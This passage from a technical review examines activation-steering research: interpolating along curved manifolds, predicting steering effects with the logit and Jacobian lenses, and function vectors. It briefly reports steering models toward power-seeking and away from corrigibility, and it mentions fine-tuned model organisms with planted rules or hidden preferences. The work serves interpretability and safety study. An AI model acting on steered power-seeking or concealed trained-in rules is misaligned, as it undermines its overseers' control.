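and this works out to a bell curve centred on 500 with a standard deviation of exactly 100. The final normalisation could only make it narrower, because the midpoint of two activations is never longer than the average of their lengths, so normalising it never shrinks the logits. Since Sarfati and colleagues describe steering the last layer, the extra width probably means that the model's outputs are not exact bell curves. If they have fatter tails, numbers near 300 and 700 remain fairly likely at the halfway point. Such tails would also bend the activations into a curve, so this agrees with the researchers' explanation that the straight path leaves the manifold.

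Wide outputs can also occur naturally. In another experiment, the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's output soon followed, but its spread grew first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. A wide output is reasonable when the context contains evidence for both means. Steering halfway between them may produce something similar, though this would still be the wrong result for someone who wanted outputs concentrated near 500.

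Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the mean. The probes were right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, so the mean was linearly readable even though the activations lay along a curve. Probes for neighbouring means had similar weights, and the researchers could construct a probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400 without further training. They judged the constructed probe by its cosine similarity to one trained for 350.

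This doesn't show that probes interpolate better than activations, because the distances differ. The probes were 100 apart, while the steering endpoints were 400 apart. On a circle of radius r, the straight midpoint of an arc with angle θ misses the circle by

r(1 − cos(θ/2)) ≈ rθ²/8

A quarter of the distance therefore produces only about a sixteenth of the error. The researchers also give linear, spherical and kernel formulas for interpolating probes, but all three yield the same direction at the halfway point, so cosine similarity there cannot show which is best. If the activations for each mean followed Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, the best probe weights would be Σ⁻¹ times the class averages, and the probes would lie on a straight line whenever the averages did.

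Although separate probes worked well along the whole scale, they did not provide a single good direction for steering. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further up the scale, which suggests that the relevant direction changes along it. When Sarfati and colleagues steered by adding the difference between the probe weights for 700 and 300, the outputs again departed from the intended bell curve. Using a different combination of probe weights at each point kept the curve's width steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

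### Plateaus and sudden switches

Earlier work interpolated between endpoints that did not lie on a common scale. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". They interpolated between the two activations after the first layer, ran the rest of the model from each interpolated point, and measured how far the last-layer activation had moved.

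For dissimilar pairs, the last-layer activation changed abruptly around the middle and hardly at all before or after. Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the same pattern in GPT-2. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was almost proportional to the distance travelled. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes have little effect, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

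They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books, on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The switch was sharper in larger models and later in training, and almost absent in untrained models. It was smoother, though still clear, when they interpolated after layer 7 of one model. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

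A plateau followed by a switch is therefore not enough to show that a concept lies on a curve. There is no intermediate value between "very" and "in" that the path could have missed, and the later layers alone could have created the switch. The softmax can also produce a switch. If the log-odds between two answers fall steadily from 8 to −8, the probability of the first answer stays above 90% for the first 36% of the path and drops below 10% by 64%. Janiak and colleagues measured their plateaus before the softmax, so the softmax cannot explain them, but it makes the probability jumps in the weekday experiment look more abrupt.

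The 2026 experiments added endpoints with known values between them, so researchers can now see whether the output skips an intermediate value such as Tuesday, or spreads across many values instead of settling on one such as 500. They have also moved from describing what happens along a straight path to looking for a better path.

### Where straight paths do well

A straight path from Monday to Tuesday causes few problems because it stays close to the weekday circle, with its midpoint at 90% of the radius. One can predict this from the ratio of the distance along the manifold to the straight-line distance, which is 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. *PersonaManifold* uses the same ratio for personas. Its curved method follows the shortest chain of neighbouring activations between two personas, which is equivalent to a straight path when the ratio is close to 1.

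In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of curvature on artificial data. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere and compared two methods. One adds the mean difference directly to the activation. The other takes the mean difference in a space of products of the activation's entries, where a straight step becomes curved when mapped back to the original activations. At low curvature, both methods did about equally well. At high curvature, the straight method pushed points far off the sphere. Some of this may be overshooting, since a sphere with higher curvature is smaller and a step of the same length goes further past the target.

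Their results for language models are more mixed. The table shows the largest effect each method achieved on Llama-3.2-1B. The first four rows are changes in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour, and the rest are changes in another model's rating out of 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Straight | Curved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 14% | 24% |
| Wealth-seeking | 15% | 28% |
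| Power-seeking | 16% | 47% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21% | 17% |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Each method was ahead on four of the eight. On Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method was ahead on six, the two tied on excitement, and the straight method was ahead on humour. The largest gap was on corrigibility, 93.4% against 2.1%. On that model, straight vectors changed multiple-choice answers by at most 2.9 percentage points but raised ratings of the four traits by 61 to 90 points. The question format or the choice of strengths may therefore matter as much as curvature.

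Raval and colleagues also report that language model activations are strongly curved, but their measure cannot establish this. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then divided the length of a path through the decoded activations by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. A decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space. More importantly for interpolation, they tested how far steering could push a behaviour, but not whether points along the way produced intermediate behaviour.

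Personality sliders are a common example of gradual control along a straight line. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with the weights of linear probes for traits such as extraversion. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5, and the rating rose steadily with steering strength for the three traits they tested this way. They left out strengths that raised perplexity by more than 50%.

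The middle of such a slider is easy to get right because the strength runs from negative to positive, and at zero the model is unchanged. Hoppe and colleagues treat the steady rise as evidence of linearity, but an S-shaped response would also rise steadily. An average rating also can't show whether a model at an intermediate setting is moderately extraverted or alternates between shy and outgoing answers.

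### Mixing two steering vectors

Researchers often combine steering vectors, usually to get two behaviours at once. The baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) computes a mean difference for each behaviour and adds them all at layer 10, each with a strength of 3. The sum of two vectors points in the same direction as their midpoint and is twice as long. However, the evaluation measures whether both behaviours appear together, not whether the output lies between them.

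Even gradual movement can fail. When Hoppe and colleagues applied several independently trained probe directions at successive layers, the text became incoherent before the traits had changed much. They attribute this to a shift in the activations, because each probe had been trained on activations that no other direction had altered. They avoided the breakdown by training each new probe partly on activations that the earlier directions had shifted. Sarfati and colleagues found a related problem without steering. They measured how the activation changed with a new mean and with a new standard deviation, but the sum of these two changes did not match the model's actual activation when both had changed.

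Very few studies mix two steering vectors and measure the effect of the intermediate mixtures. The closest is *ParaGeo*, in which Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) steered GLM-4-Voice, a language model that produces speech. They computed a vector for each speaking style and moved gradually from one style's vector to another's over 192 generation steps. They also tested holding the steering fixed at the start, midpoint or end of that path. A judge model compared each result with unsteered speech from the same prompt, with a score of 50 meaning no preference.

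| Steering | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 54.17 | 37.50–70.83 |
| Start only | 56.25 | 39.58–70.83 |
| End only | 47.92 | 31.25–66.67 |
| Midpoint only | 45.83 | 29.17–62.50 |

With only 24 test items, none of these scores differs reliably from 50 or from the others. Gradual steering in the middle layers alone scored 68.75, with an interval from 56.25 to 81.25, but Liu and colleagues tried 11 versions and call the comparison exploratory. We also can't tell from the judge's preference whether speech at the midpoint had an intermediate style, a mixture of both styles, or neither.

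A more informative experiment would use a concept with several known levels, such as formality, and compute steering vectors for the highest and lowest levels from the same neutral baseline. The researcher would take the midpoint of the two vectors, rescale it to a length comparable to theirs, and generate many responses with it. The researcher would then compare the distribution of the responses' formality ratings with that of texts written at the middle level. If the responses' ratings clustered at both extremes, the midpoint would be producing a mix of very formal and very informal responses, even if the average rating matched the middle level.

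## Whether the logit lens predicts which tokens a direction promotes

The steering experiments tested what a direction v does by adding it and reading the output. Projecting v through the unembedding might predict the effect in advance, with one matrix multiplication. Each token z gets the score γ(z)·v, where γ(z) is the unembedding's vector for z.

### From a direction to token probabilities

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" with the vector (1, 0) and "London" with (0, 1). An activation of (0, 2) gives Paris a logit of 0 and London a logit of 2. The direction (1, −1) scores +1 for Paris and −1 for London, so adding it should favour Paris, and it does:

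| Strength α | Steered activation | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 0.12 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.88 |

Each unit of strength raises the Paris logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, which multiplies the odds of Paris by e², or about 7.4. The formula from Taimeskhanov and colleagues extends this calculation to a full vocabulary. Only differences between scores affect the odds. The direction (1, 1) also scores +1 for Paris, but it leaves the odds unchanged because it raises both logits equally.

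The prediction is exact here because the example adds the direction just before the unembedding and leaves out the final normalisation. A direction added at an earlier layer still has to pass through the rest of the model. If the remaining layers swapped the direction's two entries, (1, −1) would become (−1, 1) and promote London, while the logit lens would still list Paris. Using the logit lens on a direction therefore assumes that later layers leave it roughly unchanged.

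### Twenty-four pairs of answers

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether steering works for the concepts and layers where the answer can already be decoded with the logit lens. The lens score at a layer is the share of a set of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first in the whole vocabulary, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Computing this score requires no training.

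To measure steering, Billa picked one answer and computed the difference between the mean activations on prompts with that answer and on prompts with other answers. Billa then added this difference to the activations on the prompts with other answers. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the chosen answer's probability.

The main experiment used 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and even or odd. Each answer had about 88 prompts built from the same templates. Billa designed these families because an earlier set, which varied in format and number of answers, had shown a correlation of only 0.18. The table shows the rank correlation between a family's highest lens score at any layer and its largest steering effect, with the number of families in brackets.

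| Model | All families | Lens score above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 are partly due to families where neither the lens nor steering works. In Gemma, the 12 families with lens scores below 0.1 all had steering effects of 0.024 or less. Among the other 12, the effects ranged from 0.006 to 0.198, and the lens score ranked them much less accurately. With so few families, correlations of 0.50 and 0.52 are not statistically significant. Qwen2.5-1.5B is the smallest of the five models but has the highest correlation above the floor, which doesn't fit Billa's explanation that the weaker figures come from smaller models. The lens score seems useful for ruling out families where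 steering won't work, but less reliable for ranking the rest.

A low lens score may also just mean that the model rarely gives the expected answer, whatever the layout of its activations. In an experiment on five broader families, the score was 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts that Gemma answered correctly and 0.00 to 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. Gemma's lens scores also predicted steering in Qwen2.5-7B (0.85) and Llama (0.88) almost as well as those models' own scores did. Since the models do not share an activation space, this suggests that the score partly reflects how easy each family is for any model. Comparing the score with the model's accuracy would show whether the logit lens adds any information beyond accuracy.

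Vector length is another possible explanation, as it was for Braun's ranking of behaviours. Billa added each mean difference at its natural length. Of the ten families with published lengths, the two that barely responded to steering had the shortest vectors, at 2.4 and 13.9, compared with 38 to 149 for the other eight.

### When the direction points at the wrong token

Billa also applied the logit lens to the steering directions themselves, which tests more directly whether it predicts the tokens a direction promotes. In Gemma, the intended token ranked first for solid/liquid, metal/wood, singular/plural and day/night, third for Europe/Asia and eighth for mammal/bird. All six directions steered the model, with effects of 0.050 to 0.198. In three models, the intended token's score correlated with the steering effect across concepts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84.

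Parity shows why it helps to project the direction as well as the activations. The lens score for even/odd was 0.265, the sixth highest of the 25, so steering should have worked. But when the steering direction was projected, more than 13,000 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary ranked above its target, and steering had close to zero effect. The lens score measures whether the model can produce "odd" on prompts that call for it, which doesn't establish that the steering direction, a difference between two averages, points towards "odd".

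In the text, Billa also lists gender as a failure, with an effect of only 0.012, and attributes the small effect to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4. But that probability could still have risen by about 0.6. The table of families shows an effect of 0.151, the third largest. If that figure is correct, gender was not a failure.

Several other figures differ between the text and the tables, or from one table to another. The parity direction's target ranks 13,440th in one place and 15,198th in another, and the introduction gives parity a lens score of 0.02. The effect for geography questions is 0.003, 0.084 or 0.240, depending on the table, though the 0.003 comes from a different layer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", two tables give 0.350 and 0.157 at the same layer. Individual effect sizes are therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more. The main correlations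 look more reliable, since both of Gemma's can be recomputed from the table of families.

### Choosing a layer

In the five broader families, the lens score was zero in Gemma up to layer 15 of 26 and then rose steeply, as did the effect of steering. Within each family, the correlation between the two across layers was 0.72 to 0.87. Billa repeated the test with three families on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.93.

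Two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and it remained significant in every family except geography (0.37, p = 0.067), four of the five. But this control removes only a straight-line trend, and both quantities stay flat for most of the model before jumping. Billa also shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real correlation. But shuffling also destroys the trend with depth, so this test cannot separate depth from alignment with the output.

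Another of Billa's measurements suggests that depth matters more. He added small random vectors at each layer and recorded how much they changed the output. This measurement uses neither the concept nor its answer, yet its correlation with the steering effect was −0.73 to −0.99, stronger than the lens score's correlation in three of the five families.

In Gemma, always steering at layer 24 also works almost as well as choosing the layer by lens score. The table gives the steering effect at the best layer, at the layer with the highest lens score (excluding the last layer), at layer 24, and at the layer where a trained linear probe was most accurate.

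| Family | Best layer | Highest lens score | Always layer 24 | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens score beats the fixed rule only slightly, and only for arithmetic and geography. The directions for word changes and analogies also use averages over only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively. Billa mostly compares the lens score with the common practice of steering at the middle layer, which had almost no effect on these families. In a demonstration, he steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 did not change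 the output. This supports steering late for single-word answers, but it doesn't show that the logit lens is needed to decide how late.

The lens score for geography was highest at the last layer, but steering there achieved 0.1% of the best effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the geography score fell to 0.002 at the last layer. The logit lens at the output of that layer gives the model's own prediction, so its score should equal the model's accuracy. The drop therefore more likely comes from how the code handled the last activation, for example by normalising it twice, than from the mismatch in normalisation to which Billa attributes such drops.

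### Does the gap show nonlinear coding?

Billa also trained an MLP to correct each activation before the unembedding reads it:

MLPScore: the top token of Norm[h + f(h)] · W_U

Here f is a network with 512 hidden units, trained on 80% of the prompts to produce the right answer. The gap between the MLP's score and the lens score leads Billa to distinguish three regimes:

- **Low MLP score.** The model does not yet represent the concept, and no steering method can work.
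- **High MLP score, low lens score.** The model represents the concept nonlinearly. Mean-difference steering fails, but a nonlinear method might succeed.
- **High lens score.** The concept is output-aligned, and mean-difference steering works.

At layer 18 of Gemma, for instance, the MLP answered 88% of the arithmetic questions and the logit lens none. The best scores at any layer were:

| Family | Model's own accuracy | Logit lens | MLP |
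|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% |
| Word changes | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% |
| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| Geography | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100.0% |

Unlike the logit lens, the MLP is both nonlinear and trained on the task, so the gap does not show that the coding is nonlinear. A trained linear readout might have closed the gap just as well.

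The table also suggests that the MLP learned some answers itself. Gemma answered only 60.1% of the geography questions correctly, but the MLP answered all of them correctly. Billa's formula averages over all the prompts, including those used to train the MLP, so the MLP could also have memorised answers. For sequences, it may have needed to learn little more than which item comes next, such as April after March. Its score on sequences passed 50% as early as layer 1.

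Billa's linear probe is another reason to doubt the nonlinear explanation. A logistic regression on the same activations was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Taken at face value, these results mean that the information was linearly readable throughout, and that the gap arose because its direction was misaligned with the unembedding.

The 93% is weak evidence, however. If the probe's task was to separate the target answer from all the others, always guessing "other" would be right 88% of the time for arithmetic, 90% for geography and 98% to 99% for the remaining families. For arithmetic, at least, the layer where the probe was most accurate was also a good place to steer, giving 87% of the best possible effect.

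The tuned lens provides better evidence because its correction is linear apart from a constant offset. At layer 22, it raised Gemma's geography score from 0.260 to 0.698. An MLP can score at most 1, so the linear correction closes at least 59% of the gap between the logit lens and an MLP at that layer, which means that much of the apparent nonlinearity there was misalignment.

The tuned lens generally made answers appear two to five layers earlier but did not remove the gap, and Billa concludes that the remaining gap is due to nonlinear coding. This doesn't follow, because Billa trained the tuned lens to match the model's final predictions on web text, not to find the answers to these questions. A linear map trained on the questions could do better.

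The tuned lens may be especially uninformative in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix left activations almost unchanged. Its advantage over the logit lens there came from its offset, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about a particular activation.

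A researcher could test this by training a linear map on the same prompts and labels as the MLP and comparing the two on unseen prompts. The result would point to nonlinear coding only if the MLP still did better, and even then the MLP might be computing the answer itself.

The tuned lens was worse than the logit lens at choosing a layer for steering. Steering at the layers it selected gave 8% of the best effect for analogies and 47% for sequences, and slightly reduced the target's probability for arithmetic. It did find the best layer for geography, which the logit lens missed. Evidently, even when a learned correction can predict the answer at a layer, adding a vector there does not always produce that answer.

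### Steering without the right top tokens

Billa predicts that mean-difference steering fails in the second regime, where the concept is not output-aligned. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They averaged the activations of tokens shortly before backtracking, subtracted the overall average, and added the difference to the activations of a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

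The vector worked best when taken from about layer 10 of 32. It made the model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, even when Ward and colleagues computed it from activations of the original Llama model, which does not backtrack. But that vector had no significant positive projection onto the tokens for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote such tokens but steered less well.

The same vector had no such effect on the original model. The difference must come from how the reasoning model's layers respond to the vector, and the logit lens leaves those layers out. The evidence covers only one reasoning model. Random noise also made that model write "wait" somewhat more often, though the backtracking vector had a much larger effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with function vectors.

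*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows that later layers can turn different steering vectors into similar outputs. The researchers trained a vector at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how it shifted the activations at the last layer. Vectors trained at most layers produced similar shifts, and only the one trained at the last layer acted differently. Projecting the measured shift through the unembedding, instead of the vector, would include the later layers' effects, but it requires running the steered model.

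### Readable tokens that the direction does not promote

The opposite failure also happens. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) took 100 sparse-autoencoder directions from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed each direction's top 20 tokens. They then added each direction at a high strength after the words "In my experience," and measured whether the best-ranked of those tokens became more likely.

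Adding a direction in the first half of the models' layers hardly changed the probability of its top logit-lens tokens, but in the last third it often raised that probability substantially. One direction from layer 8 had five spellings of "primary" as its top tokens, but adding it did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A direction from layer 18 with "contact" as its top token made the model write "lenses". Such directions seem to represent a word in the input, and steering with them promotes the words that usually follow it.

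For one direction from layer 22, the logit lens's top tokens were "hair", "Hair" and "hairs". As predicted, applying the direction at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding directions that fail this test improves steering by a factor of two to three. Part of the evidence is circular, because one of their measures of success counts how often the same top tokens appear in the steered text. The stronger evidence comes from a benchmark in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads well and follows the instructions. The strictest filter raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The two- to threefold figure comes from comparing against lower scores that another group published for unfiltered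 directions.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) found only a modest benefit from the same test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) got better results by choosing directions by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, without checking whether the promoted tokens matched the logit lens's predictions.

### Caution and cats in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can produce a direction that promotes tokens revealing what the model learned. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in a series of scenarios, without telling it which option was safe. They changed only a small adapter in one layer. After training, the adapter added vectors along nearly the same line whatever the text was about, so in effect it had learned a steering vector.

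The ten highest-scoring tokens for the adapter in layer 22 included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". Wang and colleagues judged the top tokens for layers 20 to 29 by hand and found many of the vectors for risky and safe behaviour readable, mostly at the layers where fine-tuning worked best.

Other tasks gave unreadable vectors. In one, the model learned distances between known cities and "City 12345", a stand-in for Tokyo, and could then sometimes identify it as Tokyo. The Tokyo vector's top tokens were fragments such as "teger", "URI" and "engender". Their scores, 0.059 to 0.072, were almost as high as the safety vector's 0.07 to 0.08, so the scores don't distinguish a readable direction from an unreadable one.

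The two vectors were also used for different tasks. The safety vector could act where the model was about to choose an option. The Tokyo vector had to change how the model interpreted the name "City 12345" at later tokens, which it could do without promoting the word "Tokyo" at the name's position. The Tokyo vector also came from an earlier layer, 15, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of depth.

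In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning leaves readable directions in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer across the texts. The logit lens could read some of these averages, but Patchscope did better. It inserts the vector into a prompt in which tokens repeat and records which token the model predicts, so the later layers also process the vector.

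With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic at the best of the five positions for each model. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the same vector made the model write "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista, so the promoted words matched the listed tokens in this case. However, Minder and colleagues used another language model to tune the strength of the inserted vector, which gave Patchscope an advantage over the untuned logit lens.

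These traces may be unusually clear because all the training examples shared a topic. Adding even one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened them considerably, and ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. How a model learned a behaviour can also affect what the logit lens shows. In a case study from *How to train your model organism* (2026), the lens showed a planted rule about the car brand BMW more clearly in the more capable of two fine-tuned models.

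### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made mean-difference directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer Anthropic. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. At about two thirds of the model's depth, most of the 12 vectors they present had readable tokens:

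| Emotion | Highest-scoring tokens | Lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| Proud | proud, pride, prid | worse, urg, urgent |
| Nervous | nerv, nervous, anx | enjoyed, happ, celebrating |
| Surprised | incred, shock, stun | dignity, apo, tonight |

The highest-scoring tokens fit better than the lowest-scoring ones. "Tonight" is hardly the opposite of surprise.

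Adding the vectors made the model write text that expressed the emotion, as the tokens suggest. It also changed the model's preferences, which no list of tokens could predict. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities by answering "A" or "B", and steered it earlier, while it read some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. A vector's top tokens may therefore name its concept correctly without showing how it will affect the model's behavior.

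A trained probe was much harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention their emotions. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

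### Including the later layers

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, replaces the logit lens's assumption about the later layers with a measurement. They calculate how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ changes the final activations at the same token and all later ones, and average over many texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

A direction v then gives token z the score γ(z)·J_ℓv. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged. In the two-token example, J_ℓ would swap a vector's two entries, so the Jacobian lens would correctly predict that (1, −1) promotes London.

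Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an unstated intermediate word, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of a planet. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens found these words more often than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, though the margin was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst because it tended to give the final answer instead of the intermediate word. On questions that require several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found with either of the other lenses.

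They also tested directions computed without any lens. For each of many concepts, they took the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this direction into a combination of 16 token directions from the Jacobian lens and a remainder. The token part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, and tried to swap that item for another. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping along the token part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

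The part of a concept's direction that makes the model name the concept can therefore be small, and a projection can miss it if the rest of the direction dominates the score. The test measures success by what the model names, which favours the token part. The remaining 93% may still affect other behaviour, such as reasoning style or tone.

Researchers already use the new lens to interpret directions. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by how well a direction matches each token's Jacobian-lens vector. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a successful replication of the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, while *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes a failed attempt on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

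The logit lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The lens describes the average effect of adding a small amount of a direction, so it can miss a direction that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others, or one that has an effect only at higher strengths. The backtracking vector may be an example of the second kind, since it worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

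## Function vectors that steer without naming their answers

Billa expects a mean difference to steer a model only if the unembedding maps it to the right token. The backtracking vector was an exception, and function vectors may be a whole class of exceptions. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without the examples it would normally need. The same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it cannot simply encode a single answer.

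### From worked examples to a vector

Given "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, France:", a language model continues with "Paris", although nothing in the prompt states the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the last token:

1. They ran the model on many ten-example prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
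2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They kept the heads with the largest effect across all tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and added up their averages for the task in question.

As a formula:

v_task = sum over the chosen heads of (the head's average output on prompts for the task)

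They added this vector at about a third of the model's depth, to the last token of a prompt with a new word and no examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten examples. Adding the average of the whole activation instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

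*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure from worked examples to other prompts that convey a task. The method doesn't work on every model, though. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models, and many showed no improvement.

### An instruction for the later layers

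One fixed vector could produce a different capital for each country in two ways. It could make all capitals more likely, while the model's existing knowledge of France makes Paris the most likely of them. Its top tokens under the logit lens should then be capitals. Or it could act as an instruction that a later layer combines with the country, in which case its top tokens need not be capitals.

A small example shows how an instruction could work. Suppose an activation has four entries. The unembedding reads the first as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Tokyo", and ignores the other two. The third entry, c, is +1 for France and −1 for Japan. The fourth, s, is an instruction, normally 0. A later layer adds

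4·φ(s + c − 1) to the "Paris" entry

4·φ(s − c − 1) to the "Tokyo" entry

where φ sets negative numbers to zero. Adding the vector (0, 0, 0, 1) before this layer has the following effect:

| Country | Vector added? | "Paris" | "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | no | 50% | 50% |
| France | yes | 98% | 2% |
| Japan | no | 50% | 50% |
| Japan | yes | 2% | 98% |

The logit lens gives the vector a score of zero for both cities, yet the vector produces the right answer each time. Adding it after this layer would do nothing. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that the vectors worked when added in early and middle layers, but that their effect dropped sharply in late ones.

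The formula that Taimeskhanov and colleagues use for steering in a full transformer separates the two routes. If αv is added at layer ℓ, the last activation is

h_ℓ + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the later layers write in response to the steered activation. Projecting v through the unembedding covers only the middle term. In the example, the whole effect is in R(α).

In a real model, unlike in this example, no direction scores zero on every token, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries (Gupta, 2026, *The Depth of Deception Steering*). An instruction will therefore always have some top tokens under the logit lens, but they may be unrelated to the task.

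Small models offer direct evidence for such a mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a transformer trained on sequences from several random processes. Its second attention layer condenses the sequence so far into a task vector, and the next MLP combines this vector with the current symbol to predict the next symbol. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) likewise describes MLPs as decoders that apply an inferred function to a new query.

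In large models, the evidence is mixed. Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's unembedding to its function vectors and found that most of them promoted words of the right kind. To test whether those words were enough, they built two more vectors for each task, one matching the function vector's probabilities for the top 100 tokens and the other matching them for the whole vocabulary. The last three columns give each vector's accuracy on prompts without examples.

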